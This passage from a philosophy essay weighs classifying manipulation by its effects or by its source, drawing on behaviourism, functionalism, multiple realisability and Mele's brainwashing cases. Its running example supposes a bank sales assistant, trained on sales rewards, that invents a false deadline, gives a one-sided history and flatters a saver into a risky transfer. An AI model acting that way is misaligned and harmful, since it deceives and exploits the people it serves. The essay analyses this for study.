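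Watson's rule excludes more than effect-only classification requires. It would rule out everyone's mental states, including the saver's, and leave only the transfer. Tarsney's account leaves out the influencer's mind but relies heavily on the saver's beliefs and on what she would endorse.

Behaviourists seem unable to translate beliefs into behaviour one at a time, because each translation has to mention a desire or some other mental state. The saver who believes in the deadline hurries and phones the bank before midnight only if she wants to invest. Someone with no interest in the fund can believe in the deadline just as firmly and do nothing. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised this problem in 1957.

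An evaluator can still ask both people when the fund closes and treat their answers as evidence of what they believe. This is behaviourism only in a loose sense that almost everyone accepts. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used the word in this sense for anyone who insists on testing psychological hypotheses against behaviour.

### Paw or nose

The clearest precedent for classifying by effect is the work of B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist. *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) describes how to train a hungry pigeon. The experimenter watches the bird's head against a scale on the wall, picks a height that the head rarely reaches, and opens a food tray whenever the head rises above it. Within a minute or two, the pigeon holds its head high nearly all the time.

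Skinner calls each of these movements a response, and the whole class of them an *operant*. The consequence determines which movements belong to the class. It doesn't matter which muscles the pigeon uses, as long as its head gets high enough to bring food. By the same principle, a rat that presses a lever with its paw and one that presses it with its nose have done the same thing, if both presses bring food.

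Skinner classifies rewards in the same way. A reinforcer is defined only by the fact that it reinforces, so to find out whether something is a reinforcer, we have to make it follow some behaviour and see whether the behaviour becomes more frequent. He saw nothing circular in this, but he warned that it would be circular to add that the event strengthens behaviour *because* it is reinforcing. Likewise, we can call a message manipulative because of its effect on people, but we can't then explain that effect by saying that the message was manipulative. To explain the saver's transfer, we would have to mention the deadline, and perhaps her trust in the assistant.

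An assistant trained on sales is in much the same position as the pigeon. If the accurate figures, the false deadline, the one-sided history and the compliments all lead to a transfer, and each transfer earns a reward, these behaviours belong to a single operant, which we might call closing the sale. An effect-only classification also groups them together if the transfer is the only effect it counts.

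### What a single result leaves out

But acts with the same result don't always belong to the same operant. If the experimenter had fed the rat only for pressing with its paw, pressing with its nose would have fallen outside the operant, even though it moved the lever just as far. Similarly, an assistant whose developers rewarded accuracy and one whose developers rewarded sales might give the saver the same figures in the same words, and she might make the same transfer. Skinner would count the assistants' responses as different operants because different consequences shaped them. This brings him close to Pepp and colleagues, who also think it matters why a behaviour exists.

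Skinner also thought that people who behave the same way now can respond differently to later events because of their histories. Suppose one person has had a single excellent meal at a restaurant and another has eaten well there for years. Both may be equally likely to book a table tonight. After a bad meal, the newcomer might never return, while the regular would probably give the restaurant several more chances. We couldn't predict this difference from how likely each is to book tonight.

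Skinner says something similar about an aspiring writer who stops writing after publishers reject one manuscript after another. The writer may look just like someone who is inactive for another reason, but Skinner would define each case by what caused it. So he classifies by cause as well as effect, and insists only that we look for the ultimate cause in the environment.

Skinner's objection to inner states, as quoted in the encyclopedia's entry on behaviourism, is "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant". Suppose an event in the environment causes a change inside an organism, and that change causes some behaviour. If both steps follow laws, the behaviour depends lawfully on the event, and we can state the connection without mentioning the inner change. For example, we could learn how often the message about the deadline leads to a transfer without mentioning the saver's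 alarm.

This is a reasonable argument about prediction, provided that we know enough about the environment and the person's past. Skinner's critics reply that people respond to their situation as they understand it. If the saver takes "closes at midnight" to mean that the website will be down for maintenance, the message won't hurry her. Skinner would trace her interpretation to her earlier experience, but an evaluator who knows nothing about that experience will do better to ask her what she thought the message meant. Even perfect prediction wouldn't settle how to classify influence. We might know exactly how many savers would transfer money after each version of the conversation and still want to classify lies separately from factual statements.

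### Skinner and Rogers on control

In September 1956, Skinner debated these questions with Carl Rogers, a psychologist known for therapy in which the therapist avoids directing the client. *Science* published the exchange as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956). Neither man doubted that psychologists could control behaviour, but they disagreed about whether anyone should.

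According to Dooley's *Kuhn and Psychology*, Skinner observed that people condemn coercion and compulsion but permit inducement and persuasion. He thought all four were forms of control that differed only in how effective or conspicuous they were. In his view, we approve of the weaker or less visible forms because they preserve the illusion that the person chose for herself. In an interview archived by the Dutch digital library DBNL, he urged people to ask why they don't resist control that leaves them feeling free.

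Rogers replied that science can find the best way to build a bridge, but someone first has to decide to build one. In the same way, a science of control can compare methods of control without showing that controlling people is a good idea. Classifying influence only by its effects has the same problem, because data on how many savers moved their money don't show which transfers were bad. Tarsney uses the savers' own considered judgement to decide this, but choosing that standard is itself a value judgement.

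Rogers also said that, in his experience of therapy, clients became submissive, defensive and rigid when the therapist controlled them, and more open and creative when the therapist refused to. Skinner answered that a therapist who gives up control only hands it to other forces in the client's life.

Dooley thinks the two men talked past each other because they had different standards for what counted as a fact. That seems right about free will, but Rogers's evidence from therapy is largely about outcomes. Someone who classifies influence by its long-term effects could use that evidence without deciding whether the clients really chose anything. She would want a controlled comparison first, since therapists who dislike controlling people may be biased about how well control works.

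His appeal to the experience of choosing is harder for her to use. Time's *Skinner's Utopia* quotes Rogers as saying that this inner experience is very important and that Skinner had never been willing to recognise it. If the experience matters for its own sake, a person loses something when an influence takes it away, even if the influence doesn't change what they do.

### Persuasion as a form of control

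If persuasion is a form of control, it is hard to see how Skinner could distinguish it from manipulation. His vocabulary doesn't mark the difference, because he uses "manipulate" as a neutral word for changing behaviour. His list of the ways people control one another includes a salesman's assurance that a customer will enjoy her purchase, along with bribes, Christmas music in shops and the drink that helps to close a business deal.

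Still, the list can be used to draw a distinction. One technique is to point out consequences that exist anyway, as when a golf instructor says that a different swing will stop the ball from slicing. The accurate facts in version 1 influence the saver in this way, whereas the false deadline in version 2 refers to a consequence that doesn't exist. A behaviourist can identify the difference by comparing the assistant's words with the fund's terms, without mentioning anyone's thoughts. Skinner includes gross misrepresentation among the most objectionable forms of control.

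He also says that people object to control when the controller's ultimate advantage conflicts with their own interests. Some influence, such as seduction, rewards its victims at first and has a bad reputation because of what happens to them later. That would explain what is wrong with the flattery in version 4 if the saver enjoys the compliments and then loses her money. But if the riskier fund doubles in value, she has little to complain about on either ground.

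Skinner also tries to explain why people call behaviour bad. He says they do so, roughly, when it is unpleasant for the group. He admits that such labels can arise by accident or stay in use after circumstances change. So even if he is right about why we call flattery manipulative, we might be wrong to call it that.

His explanation of resentment is more useful. If a fallen branch forces someone off the pavement, she probably won't get angry, but she may if a group of idle people does the same. Skinner suggests this is because anger has worked on people in the past but never on branches. If he is right, our readiness to resent flattery from an assistant may depend less on whether the assistant has a mind than on whether complaining helps. Complaining to the bank might well help, since the developers can retrain the assistant.

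On Skinner's view, a person's environment and past control what she does whether she is persuaded or manipulated, so he can't hold that persuasion leaves a decision to her while manipulation takes it away. Noam Chomsky's 1971 critique pointed out that Skinner wanted his book to persuade readers, yet described persuasion as a weak form of control. If persuasion differs from other control only in strength, an author has no reason to prefer a sound argument to an equally effective trick. Skinner could answer that readers who act on sound arguments do better afterwards, and so learn to trust such arguments. This is a good reason to prefer sound arguments in general, but it doesn't apply to a trick that leaves readers just as well off.

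### Pain that never shows

The best-known objections to behaviourism concern minds rather than influence. People with a strong enough motive can hide severe pain, and good actors can fake pain. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-Spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does, but whose adults have trained themselves never to wince or cry out.

A logical behaviourist might reply that super-Spartans are still disposed to say, in a calm voice, that something hurts. Putnam therefore imagined people who have given up even talking about pain and pretend not to know what the word means. They have no disposition to pain behaviour, yet it seems possible that they are in pain. If so, being in pain can't consist in having that disposition. The behaviourist could reply that they would wince if they lost their reasons for hiding their pain, but those reasons are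 mental states, which the translation was supposed to avoid.

This is a strong objection to logical behaviourism, but it barely weakens effect-only classification when the hidden state belongs to the influencer. Suppose the assistant feels contempt for the saver that never affects anything it writes to her or anyone else. Someone who classifies by effect can accept that the contempt exists and ignore it. Classifying by source would require ignoring it too, because a state that never affects the messages can't explain why the assistant sent them.

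The objection is more damaging when the hidden state belongs to the person influenced. Suppose the saver is a super-Spartan, and the assistant shames her about her finances until she transfers the money. She is miserable for months but shows nobody. Her bank statement and her answers to a customer survey are the same as they would have been if the assistant had been kind. If only observable behaviour counts as an effect, the cruel conversation and the kind one belong in the same class, which can't be right for a classification by psychological outcome.

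The defender should therefore count the misery as an effect and admit that an evaluator might be unable to detect it. She can do this and still keep the influencer's mind out of the classification.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses sensibly without thinking. His target was the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever people say. The argument goes roughly like this:

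1. Choose a length for the conversation, such as an hour. There is a limit to how much anyone can type in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. Programmers pick out every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and store them all in the machine.
3. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and sends the next line. After the judge's answer, it finds one that matches everything so far, and continues in this way.
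4. The machine replies sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge types, but it only looks things up. Block concludes that it isn't intelligent, and that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only 100 things to say at each of 50 turns, the machine would need to cover 10<sup>100</sup> conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A machine that can't be built arguably gives us little reason to distrust conversation as evidence of intelligence in real machines. But Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, so he needed only a machine that could exist in principle.

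Suppose the saver asks a lookup machine whether she has to decide tonight, and it returns a stored reply saying, falsely, that the fund closes at midnight. She panics and moves £4,000 into the fund. If Block is right, the machine didn't understand her question, and presumably it didn't intend to mislead her. But her false belief, her alarm and the transfer are the same as they would have been if it had done both. His argument therefore gives an effect-only theorist no reason to classify the influence differently. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires an intention will say that the machine didn't manipulate her, though its programmers may have. But they would say the same about much simpler software.

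Even a definition based on source might count the machine as manipulative. Suppose the programmers kept only the sensible conversations that tended to end in a sale. The deadline was then kept partly because it hurries people into buying. If it does so by bypassing their judgement, it meets Pepp and colleagues' condition, although the machine has no intelligence.

Block's argument matters more for prediction. His machine matches an intelligent adviser only in conversations of up to an hour, and after that it produces no replies. An evaluator who had watched it for 59 minutes could easily be wrong about the second hour. Even if she classified influence only by its effects, she would have good reason to look inside the machine before a bank let customers use it all day.

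The saver might also want to know how the machine works. Perhaps she followed its advice because she thought it had considered her circumstances, and would have ignored it if she had known it was looking up a stored line. Then how it works is relevant information on Tarsney's account, and hiding it could mislead her. But she might change her mind again if she learned how carefully the programmers had chosen the replies, because a stored answer to her exact question could be better than one that a tired human adviser improvised.

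## What functionalism and multiple realisability support

Logical behaviourists can't distinguish Block's lookup machine from a thinker that would give the same replies. Functionalists can, because they define a mental state partly by its relations to other internal states. Most of them also accept *multiple realisability*, the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same kind of state. This may encourage someone who wants to classify influence by what it does. If humans and octopuses can both be in pain despite their different brains, perhaps flattery and false deadlines can both be manipulation despite working differently.

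### The same reply and a different next state

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a pain, a belief or a desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's deliberately simple example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. On this view, any creature with a state that plays this role can be in pain, even if its insides are silicon.

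An early version, machine state functionalism, uses a table to describe a mind. For every combination of an internal state and an input, the table gives an output and the next internal state. The table below describes two very simple sales assistants.

| Assistant | Current state | What the saver does | Reply | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Hesitates | Compliment | 1 |
| B | 1 | Hesitates | Compliment | 2 |
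| B | 2 | Hesitates | False deadline | 2 |

When the saver first hesitates, both assistants compliment her, with the same effect on her. But B has moved to state 2, so if she hesitates again, B will invent a deadline, while A will compliment her again.

A behaviourist could also describe this difference by saying that B tends to lie to people who hesitate twice. Functionalists add that state 2 is a real state of B that causes the lie. They also avoid the problem Chisholm and Geach raised for behaviourism, because they can define one mental state by referring to others. For example, they can define the belief that it will rain as a tendency to take an umbrella after reading the forecast *while wanting to stay dry*.

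The table can also give probabilities. If B in state 2 invented a deadline only one time in ten, an evaluator who hesitated twice in a single test would usually see nothing wrong.

A state in such a table is the state of the whole system, so the table has no separate entries for a belief and a desire. Most functionalists now use a method from the philosopher David Lewis instead. They write down a theory of how mental states cause behaviour and one another, then replace each mental word with a variable. The simple theory of pain becomes:

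There are states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that bodily injury tends to cause *x*, *x* tends to produce *y*, *z* and *w*, and *x* tends to produce wincing or moaning.

Here *x* is pain, and the other letters stand for the belief, the desire and the anxiety. The sentence contains no words for mental states, but it defines all four at once by their relations to injury, behaviour and each other.

### Octopuses and banknotes

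In *The nature of mental states* (first published in 1967), Putnam (1975) argued against the view that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Its defenders would have to find a physical state that occurs in every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and that couldn't occur in any creature unable to feel pain. They would also have to do this for every other psychological state. If hunger had one physical basis in mammals and another in octopuses, the theory would fail.

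Putnam thought it very unlikely that pain has the same physical basis in every species, but he didn't rule it out. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost identical structures, although they evolved from different kinds of cells, so evolution might conceivably have produced the same physical basis for pain everywhere. He proposed that pain is a functional state as a better hypothesis. His opponents could have defined "the mammal state or the octopus state" as a single physical state, but he dismissed this as ad hoc.

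Putnam also said that when two systems behave alike, we have some reason to suspect that their functional organisation is similar, but a much weaker reason to suspect that their physical details are. He therefore treated similar behaviour as evidence of a shared role, not as the role itself.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to sciences such as economics. Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, is a generalisation about monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills or by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of all of them would be a long list of things with little in common, and that list would appear in no law of physics. If economists had a separate category for every physical form of money, they would lose their general laws about money.

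Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have their own kinds, which cut across the kinds that physicists recognise. The generalisations of these sciences will have exceptions, which the physical details can explain.

### Manipulation as a role

Neither Putnam nor Fodor was writing about manipulation. Applying their reasoning to influence is a separate step, which one could set out like this:

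1. Flattery, false deadlines and selective facts can all play the same causal role.
2. An influence is manipulative because it plays that role.
3. So manipulation is one kind of influence with many mechanisms.

If people can manipulate each other with flattery and also with false deadlines, Putnam's argument implies that manipulation can't be identical to either technique. It doesn't show that the two techniques share a role, or what that role would be.

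The role can't simply be to get a hesitant saver to make a transfer, because accurate facts can play that role too.

Tarsney's definition suggests a better role, which is to move people away from what they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. This excludes most honest advice and doesn't mention how the person thinks, so someone who classifies influence by its effects could accept the argument with this role in it. Someone who cares about process could choose a different role and write it in Lewis's style:

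There is a state that the message tends to produce in the saver, that tends to keep her from weighing facts that matter to her choice, and that tends to lead to the transfer.

The state might be alarm at the deadline, which leaves her no time to weigh the facts. It might also be an inflated opinion of her own judgement, so that she sees no need to weigh them, or an impression of the fund that omits its losses. Accurate facts don't normally produce such a state, so this role excludes them.

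Under either definition, it doesn't matter whether the message comes from a neural network or a salesman. Endicott's *Multiple Realizability* (2005) describes how one type of thing can be made from different mechanisms as well as different materials. A neural network and a salesman differ partly in material. Flattery and false deadlines are different techniques, but that difference needn't matter to the definition either, provided both play the role.

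But the Lewis-style definition has to include the saver's processing, because that is part of the role. Suppose two savers receive the false deadline and both transfer £4,000. One panics, while the other doesn't believe the deadline, spends the evening reading the fund's terms and decides she wants the fund anyway. The message played the role only in the first conversation. Leaving out what each saver was thinking would be like defining pain by injury and wincing alone, which is the behaviourist approach that functionalists rejected.

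Someone who prefers to classify by effects can reply that many functional kinds don't require any specific process between input and output. The philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor mention mousetraps. A device is a mousetrap if it catches mice, whether it uses a spring or glue. So the two sides could agree about functionalism and still disagree about whether manipulation is more like pain or a mousetrap. Multiple realisability doesn't settle this, because pains and mousetraps are both multiply realisable.

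### Mechanisms that are also roles

A mechanism on one level is often a role on the level below, as the savings case shows, so classifying by role isn't necessarily an alternative to classifying by mechanism.

| Level | Role | What could play it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's business | Bring in revenue | Fund sales, account fees |
| The conversation | Get the saver to make a transfer | Accurate facts, flattery, a false deadline |
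| The saver's thinking | Make waiting seem costly | A false deadline, a countdown clock, a claim that few places remain |
| The saver's brain | Produce alarm | Perhaps several patterns of neural activity |

The saver's alarm is part of the mechanism that leads to the transfer, but it is also a role that different patterns of brain activity might play. Similarly, flattery is a mechanism for selling funds, but many different sentences can flatter, so a classifier has to recognise what they have in common. El-Sayed and colleagues' category of manipulative strategies, which includes gaslighting and threats, is already considerably more abstract than the wording of any message.

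Multiple realisability can favour a more abstract description over a more detailed one, but that description may still be about how someone thinks. It therefore doesn't favour outcomes over mechanisms in general. We need another reason to choose between levels of description, such as what we want to predict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. If we know what he saw and that he knows the emergency number, we can predict that he will dial another 1. We couldn't predict this from a description of his muscle movements so far.

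An evaluator who knows that assistant B keeps trying until it makes a sale can predict that it will try something else if the compliments fail. She couldn't predict that from a list of the compliments it has used so far. But to predict whether a particular saver will change their mind tomorrow, she would do better to find out whether the saver is alarmed or just misinformed. The first prediction depends on the assistant's goal and the second on the saver's state of mind, so one classification may not serve both.

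### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted for the sake of argument that mental states are multiply realised, but thought this counted against a unified science of psychology. He compared pain to jade. People once took jade for a single mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures.

Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite, so the generalisation that jade is green makes a claim about each. If millions of green samples all turned out to be jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite, even though the samples had seemed to support both claims.

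If we could generalise from observed cases to any class that contains them, we could "confirm" almost anything. Observing many green emeralds supports the claim that all emeralds are green. If it also supported the claim that everything that is either an emerald or a raven is green, it would support the claim that all ravens are green.

One could object that any class can be split in two, as emeralds can be split into African and non-African. Kim replied that this split is harmless because the two groups are similar in the ways that matter, so we can use observations of one to predict the other. Jadeite and nephrite may not be similar enough for such predictions.

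Kim thought pain had the same problem. Suppose experiments on humans show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If a Martian's pain works through a very different physical mechanism, we have little reason to expect the same result in Martians. He thought the pattern holds in humans because of how human brains work, so we would need one theory of human pain and another of Martian pain. We could still use the word "pain" for both, as we use "jade" for two minerals, but pain would not be a single natural kind.

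Fodor tried to avoid this conclusion by denying that a list of unrelated physical states can appear in a law. Kim replied that if pain occurs exactly when something on the list does, Fodor has to explain why pain can appear in a law when the list can't. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on the variety of the mechanisms to show that psychology is independent of neuroscience, because the more varied the mechanisms are, the harder it is to explain why the same psychological laws should hold for all of them.

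### One remedy or several

We can test whether manipulation is a useful category by checking whether a remedy that works against one form of it also works against the others. This test adapts Kim's worry, though he wasn't discussing influence.

In the savings case, a bank might try any of three remedies. The entries below are guesses about a hypothetical case.

| Remedy | False deadline | Good years only | Flattery |
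|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to cancel | Probably helps, because midnight passes and the fund stays open | Helps little unless she looks up the losses | Might help if her confidence fades |
| A sheet with the fund's terms and full record, given before the transfer | Helps if she reads it | Helps if she reads it | Helps little if she thinks she needn't read it |
| A notice that training rewarded the assistant for sales | May lead her to check the deadline | May lead her to ask what is missing | May lead her to discount the compliments |

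An average could hide these differences, as the word "jade" hid the difference between two minerals. Suppose a regulator gives 1,000 manipulated savers two weeks to cancel. An assistant hurried 900 of them with false deadlines, and 540 of those cancel. It flattered the other 100, and only 5 cancel. The overall cancellation rate of 54.5% makes the cooling-off period look like a fairly good remedy for manipulation, even though it is almost useless against flattery. If a bank's assistant switched from deadlines to flattery, few savers would cancel.

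The notice about training looks like the best candidate for a shared remedy, but it might also make savers distrust accurate facts. If it reduced the influence of everything the assistant told them, its effect would be evidence about persuasion by sales assistants in general, not about manipulation in particular. A fair test would therefore include a group who heard only the accurate facts. The remedy should undo many of the transfers in the manipulated groups and few in the facts-only group.

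Even a remedy that passed this test wouldn't prove that manipulation is a single kind, because the remedy could also help people nobody had manipulated. Two weeks to cancel would help a saver who typed an extra zero by mistake, for example. A failed test wouldn't show that the word "manipulation" is useless either, since doctors have good reasons to keep using the word "poison" for substances that need different antidotes.

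The remedy test assesses a definition of manipulation by its usefulness. Klenk points out that the choice of definition also affects design, because designers who start from different definitions will probably build different systems.

### How often one role has many mechanisms

Functionalists have a good reply to Kim, which is that very different mechanisms can support the same generalisations. Heat flows from a hot body to a cold one whether they are solids or gases, even though temperature has a different physical basis in each. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it is something else, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Reductionists like this example too, because it shows that physicists can reduce a multiply realised property to physics one domain at a time.

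Other properties are more like jade, such as brittleness, which the encyclopedia's entry discusses through Colin Klein's work. Materials scientists call both steel and glass brittle, but little of what they discover about brittle steel applies to brittle glass. Knowing that the members of a class have different mechanisms therefore isn't enough to determine whether the class supports general predictions, so each class has to be checked separately.

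Lawrence Shapiro doubts that there are many interesting cases of multiple realisation. Steel and aluminium corkscrews don't count as different realisations, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork and the difference between them doesn't affect how the corkscrews work. If two devices do work in importantly different ways, Shapiro thinks they will have few laws in common, and those will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice.

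In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro set out a stricter test. Two systems must perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to what the systems have in common, rather than just making them perform differently. Camera eyes and compound eyes pass this test, but the brains in a well-known ferret experiment do not. Researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could still see, but they did worse than ordinary ferrets on visual tests, so Polger and Shapiro deny that the rewired and ordinary brains performed the same function. They accept that multiple realisation occurs, but think it is much less common than functionalists have assumed.

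They also warn that two systems can behave the same way in the same circumstances without sharing a psychological function. So in the savings case, the fact that four conversations end in the same transfer gives us little reason to think that the influences in them share a role.

If we extend their test to influence, a compliment in English and the same compliment in Welsh are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, because the difference between them doesn't affect how they work. Flattery and the false deadline are better candidates for multiple realisation. Suppose the role is to stop the saver from checking the fund's terms. The deadline does this by making checking seem too slow, and the flattery does it by making checking seem unnecessary, so the two differ in how they play the role.

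But the one-sided history may not stop her from checking anything. She might carefully read everything the assistant gave her and never learn about the losses. We could include the one-sided history by broadening the role to anything that leaves her choice badly connected to the relevant facts. But the broader the role, the less we learn from it about how to help her. A researcher could probably say more about influences that stop people from checking than about everything we call manipulation.

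Functionalists have several replies to Shapiro and Polger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ken Aizawa argues that a change in one part of a mechanism can compensate for a change in another, so that two different mechanisms produce exactly the same property. For example, an assistant that flatters customers less but hurries them more might have the same effect on their willingness to check. Carrie Figdor points to brain-imaging studies in which different areas become active when different people do the same task, or when one person does it twice. She thinks at least some of these are genuine cases of multiple realisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* also treats the question as empirical, and says that memory is probably multiply realisable while water isn't.

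Part of the disagreement is about how finely to describe things. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes a human and an octopus seem to have the same mental state but different mechanisms. They think mental states and brain states would match better if we described both at the same level of detail. The same problem can arise with influence if we record only whether a customer transferred the money but distinguish dozens of sales techniques. One effect will then seem to have dozens of mechanisms. If we also recorded whether the customer checked the terms, how long she took and whether she could explain her choice, the techniques might no longer seem to have the same effect.

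### Minds and influences

Functionalism can enter this debate in two ways. As a theory of minds, it can help us decide whether an AI system has intentions. It can also serve as a model for sorting influences by their roles in an exchange. This second use extends the philosophy of mind, and people can accept either use without the other.

As a theory of minds, functionalism implies that an assistant's hardware doesn't prevent it from having intentions. Whether it has them depends on how its internal states are related, for instance whether they are related as the belief-like and desire-like states that Thormann describes. Assistant B almost certainly doesn't meet this condition, because one of its two states makes it lie to people who hesitate, but nothing in it keeps track of what they believe. Putnam suggested that a creature capable of pain would need something like a set of preferences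 and an ability to learn from experience. It would be odd to require less for an intention to deceive.

Someone could reject this theory, hold that only living brains can have intentions, and still classify influences by their roles. She would treat manipulation like a mousetrap, which can be defined by its function even if mental states can't. A functionalist about minds could decide that an advanced assistant does intend to mislead the saver, but still think that "manipulation", like "jade", is one word for several different things, in this case influences that work in different ways. He could also classify influence by its source, and say that the advanced assistant manipulates people because it intends to mislead them, while B doesn't because it has no such intention.

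Functionalism therefore doesn't imply that an AI system must be a manipulator if it affects people as a human manipulator does. A functionalist would want to know about the system's internal states, and wouldn't infer an intention from an effect on someone else. A printed leaflet announcing a false deadline could alarm the saver as much as the assistant did, but no functionalist would attribute a desire for her money to the leaflet.

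## Whether the same end state can differ because of its history

A leaflet and an assistant can alarm the saver equally, but one evening's alarm is a minor similarity. Suppose instead that two people end up with the same values and beliefs about how to live, one through years of reflection and the other because somebody secretly conditioned her. If they still differ in a way that matters, even a complete description of their present minds would not capture that difference.

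### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele introduced the best-known pair of this kind in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Cyr retells a later version in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years, and is sure long days in the office would ruin her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists, who decide that Ann is productive because of her unusual hierarchy of values. Brainwashers then give Beth the same hierarchy and erase every value that competes with it. Afterwards, Beth stays late to review a manuscript for a journal, which she wouldn't have done before.

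The case supports an argument about *autonomy*, or governing oneself:

1. After the brainwashing, Beth has the same relevant values as Ann and is just as able to reason from them and act on them.
2. If autonomy depended only on a person's present mind, Beth's devotion to philosophy would be as autonomous as Ann's.
3. Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's isn't.
4. So autonomy doesn't depend only on a person's present mind.
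5. The relevant difference between them is how they came to have their values.
6. So autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

One could resist step 5 by arguing that something is wrong with Beth's present mind. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, considers David Shoemaker's suggestion that people under mind control can't reflect critically on the motives implanted in them. Weimer answers that brainwashers needn't remove this ability. They could make the new values so central that Beth uses them to judge the rest of her life but seldom questions them. Many people who haven't been brainwashed also treat their deepest values this way.

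Someone who classifies influence by its effects can reply that an effect is a change, and that Ann and Beth didn't change in the same way. Beth lost values she had spent years refining, while Ann lost nothing. To remove this difference, we can add a third philosopher, Carol, who starts with the same mind as Beth. Carol talks to Ann, reads about the lives of other scholars, thinks for a year and decides to live as Ann does. Beth and Carol have the same starting point and end state.

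Carol also makes Beth's case harder for Tarsney. If we extend his definition from statements to brainwashing, the test is whether the dean moved Beth away from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. In the original story he presumably did. But Carol had the same mind as Beth, and she endorsed Ann's way of life once she had the relevant information and enough time to think. Beth would have too, so the brainwashing moved her towards a life she would endorse. She might still object to being brainwashed into it, but she would be objecting to the process.

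### From brainwashing to ordinary influence

Beth's case is far more extreme than a guilt trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reprogramming of most of someone's mind *global manipulation*, and notes that few philosophers have asked how it relates to the ordinary kind. If global manipulation takes away all of a person's freedom, ordinary manipulation might take away a little, but the thought experiment doesn't show this.

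Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a condition that applies only to drastic cases. It concerns responsibility for an action, which is related to autonomy but not the same thing. Roughly, a person isn't responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent, suddenly and radically changed them so that the action became attractive.
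4. As a result, she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or can do so only because of values that the manipulators gave her.

Mele's clearest example is an exceptionally kind person who worked hard to become kind and wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer. Beth may not meet the first condition, since someone who values many things above philosophy can still want to stay late occasionally. Failing to meet it wouldn't make her responsible, because Mele offers his list of conditions as one way of losing responsibility, not the only way. The saver certainly doesn't meet the first condition, because nothing in her values ruled out moving £4,000 into a riskier fund.

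Mele's condition requires only that a certain kind of history be absent. He avoids requiring a good history because we can imagine beings who come into existence with adult minds. If such a being could be responsible for its first action, then nobody would need a past to be responsible, although some pasts would still rule responsibility out.

Another variant separates lost autonomy from manipulation. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe Natalie, a kind woman whose values change overnight because of a strange electromagnetic storm. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. Anyone who thinks that manipulation deprived the kind person of responsibility will probably think that Natalie isn't responsible either, but nobody manipulated her. So even if a bad history makes someone's values less her own, we would still need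 to know something about the source, such as the dean's plan, to conclude that she was manipulated.

### What matters now

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers widely agree that brainwashing threatens autonomy but disagree about why. Harry Frankfurt thinks autonomy and responsibility depend on how a person's desires fit together when she acts, not on how she came to have them.

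In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) explains the view with Frankfurt's example of two drug addicts. Both have an irresistible desire for the drug. One is glad to have this desire and wants it to move him, while the other hates it and fights it. Both give in, but only the willing addict identifies with the desire he acts on, so he may be responsible for taking the drug even though he couldn't have stopped. Frankfurt's account is therefore structural, because it distinguishes the men by how they regard their desire rather than by whether they take the drug.

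On this account, Beth can be as autonomous as Ann, because she wants to work, wants to be someone who wants to work, and has no reservations. Mele quotes Frankfurt as saying of such a person that "it really does not matter how he got that way". But Frankfurt does require the person's desires to be reasonably well integrated with the rest of her mind. If the brainwashers had left Beth with her old friendships and a constant sense that something was wrong, she might fail his test too.

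Nobody chooses the values she starts life with. When children first become responsible for anything, it must therefore be for actions that flow from values they have only by luck. Cyr argues that if they can be responsible for such actions, manipulated adults can be too, since there is no relevant difference between the two cases.

Mele doubts that luck makes the cases so similar. Suppose manipulators give Mickey, a kind little boy not yet responsible for anything, a nasty child's values overnight, and he gleefully does something unkind the next morning. It seems unfair to blame him, although he wasn't responsible for his earlier kindness either. Mele points out that Mickey had already learned from the results of his behaviour and so had some control over what he valued. The manipulators also replaced those values with very different ones, and he would have been very unlikely to be unkind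 otherwise. This seems to me the better account of Mickey, though it depends on the sense that blaming him is unfair, which a committed structuralist may not share.

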